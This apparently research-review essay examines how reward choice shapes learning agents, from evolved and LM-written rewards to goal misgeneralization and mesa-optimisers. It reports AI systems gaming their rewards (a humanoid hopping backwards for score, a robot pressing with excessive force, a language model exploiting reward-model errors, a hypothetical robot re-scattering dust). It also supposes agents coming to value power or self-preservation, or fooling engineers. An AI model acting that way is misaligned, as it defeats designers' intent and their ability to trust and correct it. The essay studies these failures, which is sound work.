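| Random ABC | B is worth −0.5 to 0, C is worth 0 to 0.5 | Whether A, worth −1 to 1, is better than C | Trying A and C, then keeping to the better one |
| Key-Box | No box opens without the key | Which box is worth most | Fetching the key, then choosing boxes as in Random ABC |
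| Non-stationary ABC | A and C swap values every 250 episodes | Which of them is better now | Taking the better one, but less firmly just before a swap |

In Random ABC, an episode ends when the agent reaches an object, and a life has 50 episodes. An agent that always goes to C earns 0.25 per episode on average, or 12.5 over its life. An agent that tries A and C once each and then always goes to the better one earns about 19. The first visit to A earns nothing on average, so an agent that judged each episode separately would go to C instead, but the learned reward makes that first visit worthwhile.

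Key-Box is the closest match to the thirsty animal. The designer gives no reward for picking up the key, but the agent has to fetch it again in every episode. Since the key, the boxes and the agent start in random places, there are more than three billion possible states. Agents with the designer's reward never learned to open a box, while agents with the learned reward explored almost optimally. This is better evidence than the thirst penalty that a search can find a useful step by itself, because the reward network received the layout of the grid rather than a short list of useful features. However, Zheng and colleagues plot the learned reward for the two ABC tasks but not for Key-Box, so we can only infer from the agents' performance that the network rewards picking up the key.

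In all four tasks, agents did much worse when Zheng and colleagues replaced the reward's recurrent network, which has memory, with one that received only the current step as input. Scoring single episodes instead of lifetimes also hurt performance in every task except Empty Rooms. But even lifetime scoring gives little weight to distant gains. It discounts by a factor of 0.99 per step, so a gain 500 steps away counts for less than one percent of an immediate one. The search for rewards would probably still miss the benefit of opening boxes that stay empty for 10,000 steps.

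### Curiosity that stops in time

In Empty Rooms, the search produced something like curiosity without anyone asking for it, and the curiosity ended once the agent had found the goal. Zheng and colleagues also tried two hand-designed curiosity rewards, one for rarely visited states and one for prediction errors. Both made the agents explore but then interfered with returning to the goal. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) cites a more extreme case, in which a curious agent learned drastically more slowly when it had a television and could change the channel.

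Rewarding an agent for changing its beliefs can fail too. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) shows that a series of small updates can earn more reward than complete information. Suppose an agent considers two possibilities equally likely, and its reward is the total change in the two probabilities. Learning the answer at once changes each by 0.5, for a reward of 1. A vaguer source might first make the agent 75 percent confident in one possibility. The second update is equally likely to make it certain or return it to 50 percent, and if it returns to 50 percent, a third update brings it to 75 percent again. The average reward is 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.25, although the agent ends up unsure half the time. A search that scores rewards by the designer's objective could reject such a reward for this reason.

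### Transfer to other agents

Zheng and colleagues used Random ABC to test whether the learned reward would help types of agents that the search had not used. It helped agents with left swapped with right and up swapped with down, and agents with four extra diagonal moves. It also helped Q-learning agents, although the search had used only actor-critic agents, which learn a policy and a value function together. The reward depends on where the agent goes rather than on which action it takes to get there, so it still applies when the actions change.

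A comparison network called RL² stored what it had learned about the whole set of tasks directly in its policy. With the original actions, RL² did better than agents with the learned reward, because those agents had to start from random behaviour. When the actions were swapped, RL² did poorly. A designer who expects to keep the same agent may therefore gain more by storing knowledge in the policy than in the reward.

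This successful transfer is consistent with Booth and colleagues' finding that a reward's rank with one learner poorly predicted its rank with another. The Q-learning agents did better with the learned reward than with the designer's, but nobody searched for the best reward for a Q-learner. The test also covered only one small room with three objects.

### Evolved rewards for game events

In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) worked on a much larger problem, capture the flag in the video game Quake III Arena. Two teams of two have five minutes to take each other's flag and carry it home. Tagging an opponent sends them back to base and makes them drop any flag they are carrying. The agents see only the pixels on their screen, and the map changes every game.

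The designer's objective is to win the game, in which an agent makes 4,500 decisions. Agents rewarded only for the result learned nothing, so Jaderberg and colleagues gave each agent its own table of rewards for 13 events, such as picking up the flag, capturing it or tagging an opponent. They trained 30 agents at once. From time to time, an agent that was losing to another copied its opponent's policy, reward table and settings, with random changes of 20 percent to some of the values. Each agent played about 450,000 games.

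Early in training, the tables gave a large reward for picking up the opponents' flag, which is the first half of a capture. Later, the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for losing a flag to the other team both doubled. The pickup reward shrank, probably because agents that already capture flags reliably need less encouragement to pick them up. Similarly, the inherited preference for food in Ackley and Littman's simulation decayed once the creatures approached food from birth.

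The tables are weaker evidence about intermediate steps than they seem. Jaderberg and colleagues set the signs of the starting rewards by hand, making the reward positive for picking up the flag and negative for being tagged. The search then changed rewards by 20 percent at a time, which can't reverse a reward's sign or bring it to zero. It could therefore adjust the size of the reward for picking up the flag, but that reward stayed positive for every agent throughout.

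Evolving the sizes of the rewards still seems to have helped. The cleanest comparison replaces only the evolved table with the game's standard points, which are 6 for a capture, 1 for picking up the flag and so on. On a version of the game without opponents, agents with the standard points captured 14 flags per match and agents with evolved rewards captured 23. Adding a network that also worked on a slower timescale raised this to 37, so other changes contributed at least as much to the well-known result that the full agents beat strong human players. Nobody had selected the agents for this version of the game, so the measure is indirect.

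The evolutionary process selects rewards by the designer's objective, as the optimal reward problem requires. But it evaluates each reward together with a partly trained policy, so it selects rewards that are useful to an agent at its current stage of training. The opponents also improve during training, so the environment distribution keeps changing. Winning is not one of the 13 events, so the space of permitted rewards excludes the objective-only reward, and the best permitted reward is not guaranteed to do at least as well as that one.

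*The Reward Problem* (Mathewson, 2024) reviews several cases in which people solved similar problems by hand. For the team game Dota, experts wrote the reward as a weighted sum of game signals and adjusted it only a handful of times. An agent whose reward depended only on winning or losing still learned, but about ten times more slowly, and it stopped improving for a while. In the racing game Gran Turismo, researchers at Sony first rewarded progress around the track. When the opponent was fast enough, the agent learned to follow it without risking a collision, so they added a reward for passing. The researchers judged each reward by its results, but they didn't search for rewards systematically.

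### Reward code written by language models

In *Eureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) had the language model GPT-4 write rewards as program code. They took their definition of the problem from Singh and colleagues. GPT-4 reads the code of a simulated world and a description of the task, then writes 16 rewards, and the learning method PPO trains a robot with each. GPT-4 then receives the best reward, its score on the designer's objective, and a record of how each part of the reward changed during training, and writes 16 revisions. Each run has five rounds, and five separate runs produce 400 rewards per task.

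Eureka's evaluation covers 29 tasks, 20 of which involve a pair of robot hands. According to the paper's summary, Eureka's rewards beat those of human experts on 83 percent of the tasks. In the detailed results, Eureka's rewards were better or about equal on 24 of the 29 tasks, which is also 83 percent, so the figure appears to include ties. On the other hand, the PPO settings had been tuned for the human rewards, which put Eureka at a disadvantage.

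One printed reward is for a hand that has to turn an object to a target position. In its final form it is

0.5 × rotation + 0.3 × closeness − 0.2 × speed penalty

where closeness depends on the distance from the nearest fingertip to the object. Only the rotation matters to the designer, so this reward values a means in the same way as the thirst penalty did. The first draft appears to have added the distance itself, which would have rewarded the hand for keeping away, until a revision reversed the effect.

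The idea that touching the object is useful probably did not come from the search. GPT-4 included the fingertip in its first draft, before it had any results, and it had learned from large amounts of human-written text. But most of the rewards correlated only weakly with the experts' rewards, particularly on hard tasks, so they were not simply copies of human ones. A few correlated negatively and still did much better. Ma and colleagues suggest that people usually know which quantities matter but are worse at combining them into a reward.

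Eureka addresses the optimal reward problem for one learner, PPO with fixed settings. The main difference from Singh and colleagues' work is that Ma and colleagues judge a final reward by the best of ten policies saved during training, instead of by everything that happens in an agent's life. Mistakes during training don't count against a reward, so one that makes a robot learn dangerously can still score highest.

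### Newer searches and what they select

Several later systems change how the language model searches. *RF-Agent* (2026) arranges the candidates in a tree and returns to promising branches, *R^2E* (2026) gives copies of the model different roles, and *MLREF* (2026) reuses parts of earlier rewards. The language models have also improved. *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) runs a version of Eureka with GPT-6 Astra, but only as a baseline, with four rewards per task instead of the original 400.

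*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six published methods with equal amounts of training. REvolve did best on three of four groups of tasks, and the other five methods were hard to tell apart. The study also tested 30 individual design choices. Only four clearly helped, and they were simple, such as summarizing the feedback for the language model. Extra rounds of revision helped less and less, probably because most of the rewards were weighted sums and the later rounds mainly adjusted the weights.

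This makes the rewards less surprising than one might expect when any program is allowed. For a robot that has to press a button, Eureka's rewards had terms for reaching the button, pressing it and staying centred. Success rates ranged from 0 to 89 percent across the eight candidate rewards in one round. The instructions given to the language model also influence the form of the rewards. The prompt printed in *RDA* (2026) includes instructions to scale each component to between 0 and 1, add the components up with weights, and give a single large reward for success.

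High scores sometimes came from behaviour nobody wanted. In the same comparison, 9 of 67 policies for a simulated humanoid that should walk or crawl got more than 75 percent of the available score, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. Two simple scripts scored about as well by hopping backwards or rocking in place. Only two people rated the videos, both authors, but hopping backwards is clearly not the intended behaviour. In another task, a robot scratching a patient's itch at one point pressed on the simulated arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

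These failures can occur even when the optimal reward problem is solved perfectly, because the problem takes the designer's objective as given. If an agent can score highly without walking, the best reward may produce hopping. The system in *RDA* has a further difficulty because it never uses the benchmark's score. A second model rates task completion from videos of the robot, so the search optimises a proxy for the objective and only resembles the original problem. The human raters' judgments of completion correlated well with the benchmark for simple arm movements (0.78), but poorly for the patient-care tasks (0.36) and the humanoid (0.26).

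### Why an accurate reward model can teach badly

Language models provide a test of the objective-only reward in a different setting. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of pairs that it ranks correctly. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that a language model can learn very slowly from a perfectly accurate reward model.

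Accuracy depends only on the order of the rewards, but learning depends on the distances between them. Suppose a language model gives a good and a bad answer with equal probability. In the simplest kind of policy, with a separate parameter for each answer, the push towards an answer y is

π(y) × [r(y) − average reward]

where π(y) is its probability and r(y) its reward. With rewards of 1 and −1, the push towards the good answer is 0.5. With rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 the order is the same, but the push is only 0.005.

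Multiplying every reward by 100 would fix this example, so Razin and colleagues put all rewards on a common scale in their experiments. A reward model can still fail if it uses most of its range to distinguish answers that the language model almost never gives. They measure this by the reward variance, which is the average squared distance between the rewards for the language model's own answers and their mean. In their first theorem, they prove that the training time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3. If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, this lower limit rises tenfold.

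A very inaccurate reward model can train a language model quickly by comparison. Suppose the reward model gives one excellent answer a far higher reward than any other and ranks all the rest in the wrong order. With 1,000 possible answers, it ranks only 0.2 percent of the pairs correctly, but training quickly makes the excellent answer more likely if the language model already gives it sometimes. If the language model practically never gives that answer, it learns nothing from the same reward. The best reward model therefore depends on the language model, just as the best reward in the grid worlds depends on the agent.

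In the main experiment, Razin and colleagues used a large existing reward model in place of human judgment, so they could also train the learner directly on the designer's objective. The learner was Pythia-2.8B, a small language model. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the learner's own answers and other answers, and built a sixth by shrinking the differences between the objective's scores without changing how it ranked answers.

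| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the learner's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained only on the learner's own answers | 0.630 | 66% |
| Reward model trained only on other answers | 0.314 | 59% |
| Designer's objective | 0.256 | 100% |
| Designer's objective, flattened | 0.111 | 100% |

The language model improved much more slowly with the flattened objective than with less accurate reward models. For the first couple of passes through the data, it also improved more with one imperfect reward model than with the designer's objective itself. With longer training, progress with the imperfect models levelled off sooner, and it could even reverse as the language model learned to exploit their errors. Improvement after one pass had a correlation of 0.83 with variance, and 0.94 with variance and accuracy combined. These correlations are based on only six reward models, one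 of which was built to have low variance. A further experiment with four public reward models confirmed that the best one differed between language models.

This matches weak mitigation, in which some other reward beats the objective-only one. That advantage depends on how the learner uses the reward. If a system generates many answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, a perfectly accurate reward model is always best.

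The experiment does not solve the optimal reward problem, though, because nobody chose the reward models for how well they would work in training. They learned to predict preferences, and some turned out to work well as training rewards. They also score whole answers, so their success does not show that a good reward values intermediate steps. It supports only the more general claim that the objective-only reward may not be the best one.

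### Rewards on the way to an answer

When a program can check the final answer, as in mathematics, developers can reward a language model for being correct and add smaller rewards for other things. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses Singh and colleagues' terms, calling the reward for a correct answer extrinsic and a reward for putting the reasoning and the answer between the right markers intrinsic. The markers are useful because the checking program needs them to find the answer. The paper argues that the correctness reward is enough to define the best policy, but that the formatting reward can help the model learn it.

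It also discounts the correctness reward, but no other, so that a correct answer is worth more when it comes sooner. The agent reward differs from plain correctness in these two ways, but the researchers chose both from general considerations and did not search among alternatives for the reward that led to the most correct answers.

*BAPO* (2026), a method for training models that search for information, adds a reward for admitting ignorance. The model tries each question several times, and if no attempt is correct, those that ended with "I don't know" earn the reward. A model could exploit this by always giving that answer, because then no attempt would be correct. The method therefore switches the reward off at some stages of training, depending on how often the model admits ignorance and how varied its attempts are. Like the evolved rewards in capture the flag, this reward changes with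 the learner, but people wrote the rule for changing it. Admitting ignorance is also arguably part of what the designer wants, rather than a means to correct answers.

A reward for each sound step of reasoning would be more like the reward for drinking, with a similar risk that a model could gain more by adding steps than by finishing. Metoyer analyses a reward that limits this gain, for agents that fetch keys and open doors. The agent has needs that grow over time, and its reward at each step is the drop in its total unmet need. If the need grows back, the agent loses reward, much as it does under potential-based shaping when it undoes its progress. The rewards over an episode cannot total more than the need at the start, which is 0.75.

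Therefore, if the agent can earn more than 0.75 in total by solving the task, every optimal policy solves it. Metoyer worked this out after the experiments, in which some agents had kept repeating the intermediate steps anyway. Under the limit, endless repetition can't be the best policy, but a learner may still fail to find the policy that is.

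## Does training turn means into ends?

In the experiments so far, a person or a search process chose a reward, and an agent then learned or planned with it. Developers usually train AI systems the other way round: they fix the reward and adjust the network that chooses the actions. Some researchers nevertheless expect a trained network to end up valuing useful means for their own sake, for much the same reason that the thirsty animal did better with a reward that favored being free of thirst. The inference has six premises:

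1. The trained agent is bounded.
2. Some means serve the designer's objective in most of the training environments.
3. Training changes the agent according to outcomes.
4. The best evaluation for such an agent values those means directly.
5. Training can find such an evaluation and build it into the agent.
6. The agent keeps this evaluation when the means no longer serve the objective.

An evaluation here is whatever inside the agent scores situations or plans and so determines which ones the agent chooses. If all six premises hold, the agent will pursue some things as ends that were useful only as means.

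In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) come close to making the whole inference in one paragraph. They note that humans care more about food or love than about their number of descendants, and they cite Singh and colleagues for the finding that bounded agents often score better on the true objective when they learn from a proxy, a stand-in that usually correlates with it. But in that finding, the designer gave the agent the proxy as its reward. Langosco and colleagues go a step further by using it to help explain why an agent rewarded for the true objective might adopt a proxy by itself.

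### Limits and reliable means

Every real agent has limited time, memory and computing power, but the argument requires that these limits hurt its performance on the task at hand. Looking only eight steps ahead did not hurt a planner in the world where food was never further away than that. A language model's limits may make almost no difference when it adds two short numbers, but a large difference when it runs a project for a month. The first premise is therefore true of most agents on their harder tasks, but false of many on their easier ones.

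According to *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), a means is worth valuing directly only if it has a fairly stable causal link to the objective. A key that opens a chest in every level of a game has such a link, but walking to the top-left corner for water does not if the water is somewhere else in most lifetimes.

Varied training breaks many of these links. In the video game CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they later put the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. Placing the coin at random in 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a similar experiment in which an agent trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level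 learned to find coins anywhere in the level.

Some means help with almost every goal, so more varied training would do little to break their link with the objective. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) lists the usual candidates, which include power, resources, self-preservation and the removal of obstacles. But an agent that valued one of these means directly would seldom go wrong, at least until it had more of it than the objective required. The second premise is therefore safest for means that rarely stop being useful, but the last premise is hardest to test for those same means.

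### What outcomes leave undecided

Two agents that act alike earn the same reward, whatever leads them to act that way. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a room in which pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else turns it on. An agent that values pressing the button behaves exactly like one that values light. The reward's timing is a clue, because it arrives with the light and not with the press. But if agents are evaluated only on their behavior, training cannot use that clue to favor one over the other.

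*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this goal-environment ambiguity. In its example, engineers train an agent to predict whether code is correct, and all their labels are right. The agent may learn to predict correctness or to predict what an engineer would say. Both are optimal in training, but they differ on code written to fool engineers.

Selection on outcomes therefore allows an agent to value a means, but does not by itself make that more likely than valuing the objective. Which is more likely depends on other factors, such as which kind of agent performs better or which kind training can reach more easily.

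Current systems are also shaped by more than outcomes. Developers sometimes reward intermediate steps directly, and the means is then part of the reward, which is enough to explain why the agent pursues it. Language models first learn from text, and *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* traces most of their values to the people who wrote that text. A means such as money or knowledge could become an end for a model because people often write as if it were good in itself, rather than because of selection on outcomes.

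### Why a limited agent might do best to value means

The searches over reward functions are the best evidence that valuing a means can help a limited agent. Hubinger and colleagues explain that if training has already determined which means tend to serve the objective, the agent doesn't have to work this out while it acts, and can use its computing power to make better plans. In their example, an ordinary child avoids stubbing its toe because it dislikes pain, but a child that cared only about spreading its genes would first have to infer that the injury slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later.

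A means can also be simpler to represent than the end it serves. Early humans could not have discovered DNA from what they saw and heard, so a desire to spread their genes would have required an inborn model of what genes are, whereas food and pain relate directly to the senses.

But the experiments support only the weaker claim that a limited agent often does better with some reward other than the designer's objective. For the foraging birds, that reward did not come from any particular step on the way to a worm. Samuelson and Swinkels's creature needs a separate utility for a good only where its beliefs about that good mislead it. An agent can also get guidance from a learned value function, which assigns value to a means only for the reward it predicts.

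The advantage disappears for an agent with no limits. Sorg and colleagues expect the gain to peak at some middle level of limitation and to shrink towards zero both for agents that can hardly make use of any reward and for agents that are nearly unlimited. A system that keeps improving may therefore leave the range in which valuing means is best.

### Does greater ability remove the value or only the reason for it?

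A reward function stays the same when the agent plans further ahead. In the corridor, the bonuses that helped a planner of depth 2 were still there at depth 3, where they kept the planner from eating. Similarly, if an agent becomes more capable after training, for example because someone gives it more computing time for each decision, a value stored in its weights that used to help it could remain and become a hindrance.

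If training continues while the agent improves, an agent that loses reward by pursuing a means will tend to stop pursuing it, and will stop sooner if the loss is large. Training won't correct a stored value that doesn't reduce reward. In the corridor, the smaller bonuses did no harm at any depth, so a search that scored a deep planner would not select against them. Random drift could still slowly erode such a value, as it did the inherited liking for food in Ackley and Littman's creatures.

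Hubinger and colleagues give another reason to expect an agent to value means first and the objective later, if ever. Training makes small adjustments that improve each part of a network given what the other parts already do. To pursue a means, an agent needs a model of how its actions affect the means. To pursue the objective through that means, it also needs a model of how the means affects the objective, and this second model is useless until the first one works. So the agent is likely to get good at pursuing the means before it can pursue the objective. They call this argument informal, and it depends on the network's computation dividing neatly into such parts.

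### From a reward function to a trained network

The fifth premise, that training can build a suitable evaluation into the agent, has the least support. The reward experiments can't supply it, because there the researchers built the reward in by hand. In the optimal reward problem, the designer varies the reward r. In ordinary training, the developer varies the network's weights θ and looks for

θ* = arg max_θ J(π_θ)

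where π_θ is the policy that the weights produce and J is again the average score on the designer's objective. Nothing in this formula corresponds to r. The network may score well because it plans towards some inner goal. It may also score well because it contains thousands of small rules, such as turning left at a certain kind of wall, in which case it may have nothing that deserves to be called a value.

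Hubinger and colleagues study networks with an inner goal. They call a system an optimiser if it searches through possible actions or plans for those that score highly on an objective represented inside it. A program that plans chess moves is an optimiser. A bottle cap isn't, although somebody designed it to keep water in a bottle. If training produces a network that is itself an optimiser, which they call a mesa-optimizer, they describe its policy as

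π_θ = arg max_π 𝔼[O(π | θ)]

where O is the inner objective. Whatever process picks θ now also picks O, and O has the same role as the agent reward in the optimal reward problem. The results about rewards would then have something to apply to.

This equation closes the gap by assuming that the network runs an inner search. It also assumes that the search always finds the best policy, which is slightly too strong, because a perfect searcher gains nothing from valuing means. The argument about computing done in advance applies only to a network that searches well enough to have an objective, but not so well that the designer's own objective would serve it best.

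One of their examples shows how such an objective could be a means. A cleaning robot values each sweep of a dusty floor. In training this produces clean floors, but if the robot later finds that it can scatter the dust again, it will do so to keep sweeping. They call this side-effect alignment, because clean floors are a side effect of what the robot values. They contrast it with a robot that values dust in its vacuum cleaner and cleans floors to get it. For that robot the designer's objective is the means, and it might vacuum the dirt out of a potted plant instead if that were quicker.

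### When would a network contain a search?

Hubinger and colleagues argue that training is more likely to produce an inner search when the environment is very varied. They measure effort by how many times it halves the set of possible policies. Training has a total effort P to spend, the environment consists of N different situations, and building a network that can contribute effort x by itself in each situation costs f(x). Each situation then receives

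(P − f(x)) / N + x

because training has to spread what is left over all N situations, while the network can apply its own search to whichever one it is in.

If P is 1,000 and each unit of x uses 10 units of P, then having no inner search is best with five situations. It gives 200 units of effort per situation, while using all of P on a searching network gives only 100. With twenty situations, ready-made rules get 50 units each and the searching network still provides 100. Hubinger and colleagues describe this as a toy model with many questionable assumptions. In particular, it does not show that training by small steps can reach such a network, since a partly built search procedure may be useless.

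They also point out that a table with a separate entry for every input can never be an optimizer in their sense. A penalty on computing time discourages an inner search, but if one arises anyway, the penalty favors an objective that is quick to evaluate, such as a means.

In 2019 they thought that machine learning had not yet produced dangerous systems of this kind, and that it would be hard to tell whether a given network was an optimiser. Langosco and colleagues say that their experiments do not demonstrate one.

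### An evaluation that the agent does not follow

Some learning methods build an explicit evaluation into the system, which should make the fifth premise easier to satisfy. The CoinRun agent had an actor that chose its moves and a critic that estimated future reward. Langosco and colleagues showed the critic 950 images from different stages of the game, with and without a visible coin. Its estimates were much higher near the end of the level, where the coin had been during training, and the coin's presence made no noticeable difference.

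They then let the agent walk through the wall at the end. The critic gave its highest values just before the wall, so an agent that followed the critic would have stopped there or come back. Instead, the agent kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall. The actor's updates had used the critic's estimates, but the actor had learned a different tendency. Finding that part of a network assigns a high value to a means is therefore not enough, because that part may not control what the agent does.

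When a planner uses learned scores to pick its moves, as a chess program does, those scores control its behavior. But developers can train the scores to predict results accurately, and Hubinger and colleagues observe that this training favors good predictions even when a bad one would lead to better play. It therefore lacks the pressure behind the optimal reward problem, which favors whatever reward makes a limited agent behave best. That pressure is present if developers adjust the scores according to how well the program plays, as Sorg did in Othello.

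*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* raises a different doubt, about whether to look for a single evaluation at all. Evolved agents such as humans have no separate module for values and no single utility function. Many mechanisms throughout the body serve fitness in different ways, and one of them, such as fear, can suddenly take over. If trained networks are like this, a weaker form of the fifth premise is easier to believe. Training would build many local tendencies, and in some situations a few of them would lead the network to treat a means as an end. But the results about optimal rewards would apply less directly, because they concern an agent that maximises one reward throughout its life.

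### Turner's objection

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, disputes a related assumption, that an agent trained with a reward will come to want that reward. He defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. He argues that reward strengthens the computations that contribute to rewarded actions, rather than giving the agent a goal. When a person presses a button to reward a robot for putting trash in a can, the update strengthens the computations that led the robot to recognise the trash and pick it up. The robot's decisions did not involve pressing the button, so the update gives it no tendency to seek the button.

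Part of Turner's argument supports the inference from means to ends. He expects an agent to pursue something that accompanied reward in training before it pursues reward itself. If the goal in a maze is the only red object, he notes, selecting for reward selects equally for reaching the goal and for reaching red things. Similarly, if every chest needs a key, selecting for opening chests also selects for collecting keys.

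Turner's account also weakens the inference because it does not guarantee that training will find the best evaluation. Singh and colleagues compared thousands of complete rewards and kept the winner, whereas a training update modifies what a network already computes. On his view, an agent would come to value keys because computations about keys were active when it earned reward. Valuing keys might not be the best evaluation for an agent with its limits. Turner still finds it useful to reason about what training selects for, but mostly for thinking of possible failures, each of which then needs a plausible mechanism.

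The essay is about methods that adjust a policy directly, such as PPO. Tabular Q-learning is different, because with endless experience of every action it is certain to converge on the policy that earns the most reward. Turner replies that no real agent explores like that. If one did, the learning method could force it to become a drug addict, since the world contains drugs that it would find extremely rewarding.

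Turner later corrected his claim that reward always strengthens the computations that came before it, because this isn't true of policy-gradient methods in general. Language models learn a great deal about reward from text before reinforcement learning begins, so computations about reward could be active from the start. Turner had not yet analysed what difference this makes.

One commenter on the essay agreed that learned policies are probably not pure optimisers of anything, but was sceptical of the particular departures Turner described. Another reply, *Two notions of a goal: target states vs success metrics*, separates the states an agent acts to bring about from the measure of its success. After training ends, an agent only acts, whereas humans keep learning as they act. According to the reply, humans are born with very few target states, such as suckling, and learn the rest from feedback.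 If so, feedback creates many aims during a human life, and this is a closer parallel to training a network than the evolution of inborn tastes is. However, the claim that humans learn nearly all their target states is in tension with the evidence Singh and colleagues review that the urge to explore is built in.

### The keys-and-chests experiment

Langosco and colleagues also tested an agent on a task in which the proxy is plainly a means. The agent moves through a maze that contains keys and chests. It picks up a key by touching it, and it opens a chest by touching the chest while holding a key. Each chest it opens uses up one key. The agent earns reward for every chest it opens and nothing for keys.

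During training, the mazes had twice as many chests as keys. The agent learned with PPO from pixels, using a network without memory. The study's standard setting was 200 million steps on 100,000 different levels. Langosco and colleagues then put the agent in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, without further training.

In a training maze with three keys and six chests, every key can open a chest, so the agent never has more keys than it can use. In a test maze with six keys and three chests, three of the keys are useless. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the keys it already had, which the game displays in a corner of the screen, instead of opening the remaining chests.

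Langosco and colleagues say the agent had learned to collect as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest that keys were easier to learn about because the agent came across them more often than it got reward for a chest. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) gives a slightly different description, in which the agent had a goal of collecting keys alongside the goal of opening chests.

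Collecting spare keys lowers the agent's score even by the measure used in training. The discount factor was 0.999, so a detour of 50 steps lowers the discounted value of the last chest by about 5 percent. Training would have discouraged such detours, but no training maze had a spare key.

The experiment shows that an agent rewarded only for an end can keep competently pursuing a means after the means stops being useful. Langosco and colleagues saw this in repeated training runs, but they do not report how often the agent collected spare keys. They give only a graph in which its average reward is much lower in the test mazes. The agent also learned nothing during the test, so the experiment does not show whether it would have kept collecting spare keys after experiencing that they were useless.

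They also did not establish that the agent had a goal in any strong sense. Their formal definition compares how well two kinds of explanation fit a series of moves, one in which the mover pursues a goal and one in which it follows fixed responses. They tested it only on paths they had generated themselves on a simple grid, not on the agent with the keys. It gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the wrong place was goal-directed, and a probability of 0.07 that an aimless path was.

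### Four explanations for the spare keys

An agent might pick up a useless key for several reasons, and only one of them is that it values keys for themselves.

| Explanation | Why the agent takes a useless key | What should stop it |
|---|---|---|
| A means valued for itself | It scores having keys highly, apart from any chest | A better use of its time, but not news about chests |
| A habit | The sight of a key sets off an approach, without any comparison of results | A change in what keys look like |
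| A mistaken belief | It expects to find more chests | Evidence that there are no more chests |
| A learned value not yet updated | Keys led to chests in training, and its estimate still reflects that | Enough experience of keys that lead to nothing |

Chasing the keys in the inventory looks most like a habit, because an agent that wanted to own keys would have no reason to chase ones it already had. But an agent that valued keys and mistook the inventory display for part of the maze would do the same. The agent also reached keys in mazes it had never seen, so it was not repeating a memorized series of moves. It could still have had a more general habit, such as heading for the nearest thing that looks like a key.

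Mistaken beliefs can produce good behaviour for a long time. Hubinger and colleagues describe a robot that wants as little stuff as possible to exist, and cleans well because it wrongly believes that cleaning destroys the dirt. It would stop cleaning once it learned that the dirt still exists. Because behaviour alone does not reveal such a case, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* recommends finding out how the agent itself models the world before predicting what it will do in new conditions.

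An outdated learned value would fully explain why the agent pursues spare keys. In training, an agent that predicted one chest for each key would have been right every time. For the thirsty animal, a test could distinguish a learned value from a built-in reward, because removing the food changed the table of values but not the reward. In a trained network, both would be in the same weights, so if further training with spare keys made the agent ignore them, we couldn't tell whether the updates had corrected an old estimate or removed a stored value.

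A better subject would be an agent that can learn within a single run while its weights stay fixed, such as a network with memory. Researchers could let it discover that no chests are left and check that it predicts no further reward from keys. If it still gave something up to collect keys, a mistaken belief or an outdated estimate would be an unlikely explanation. Changing how the keys look, or requiring a new way of picking them up, would help rule out habit.

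### Newer tests with keys, coins and cheese

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) asked how many training levels must separate the means from the end before an agent learns the difference. In their version of keys and chests, ordinary levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, and separating levels had 10 keys and 3 chests. They varied the share of separating levels in training from none to all, and tested every agent on separating levels.

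With ordinary training, the agents kept favoring keys until about 10 percent of the levels separated the two goals. The threshold was also about 10 percent in a maze where a mouse had to find cheese usually placed in one corner. In another maze, where the cheese was usually on a dish, 1 percent was enough. Training for much longer made the agents only slightly more reliable in the maze with the dish, so unfinished training does not fully explain these mistakes.

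Their first theorem explains why rare cases may not be enough. Scores run from 0 to 1, and α is the share of training levels that separate the goals. An agent that pursues the proxy everywhere loses at most 1 in each of those levels and nothing in the others, so its average score is at most α below the best possible. If training can stop at any policy within ε of the best average, and α is no larger than ε, it may stop at this one. With a tolerance of 5 percent, for example, training could accept such an agent even if it fails completely in 3 percent of the levels. The theorem shows that training can produce such an agent, but doesn't show that this is likely.

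Their remedy is to choose the levels where the agent has the highest regret, which is the gap between its score and the best possible score. The agent can see which level it is in, so some policy has zero regret in every level. Their second theorem states that if training reduces the worst regret to ε, the agent scores within ε of the best possible score in each level, and therefore in any mixture of levels.

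In practice, the remedy depended on accurate estimates of regret. The best version altered existing levels at random and calculated each level's highest possible score exactly. It prevented the mistake in all three worlds, even with the smallest share of separating levels tested, 1 in 100,000. When the same method had to estimate the highest score from the agent's own results, it did worse than ordinary training on keys and chests. An agent seldom opens many chests by luck when there are only three, so the estimated best score was too low and the agent's regret looked small.

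These results are encouraging for preventing an attachment to means when developers can create the cases that matter. Hubinger and colleagues had suggested similar training but doubted that it would be enough for a complicated objective. If an objective takes n bits to describe, there are about 2ⁿ shorter descriptions, so a 30-bit objective has about a billion simpler rivals. For each rival, training would need a situation that distinguishes it from the objective. But one situation can rule out many rivals at once, as a single maze with spare keys does.

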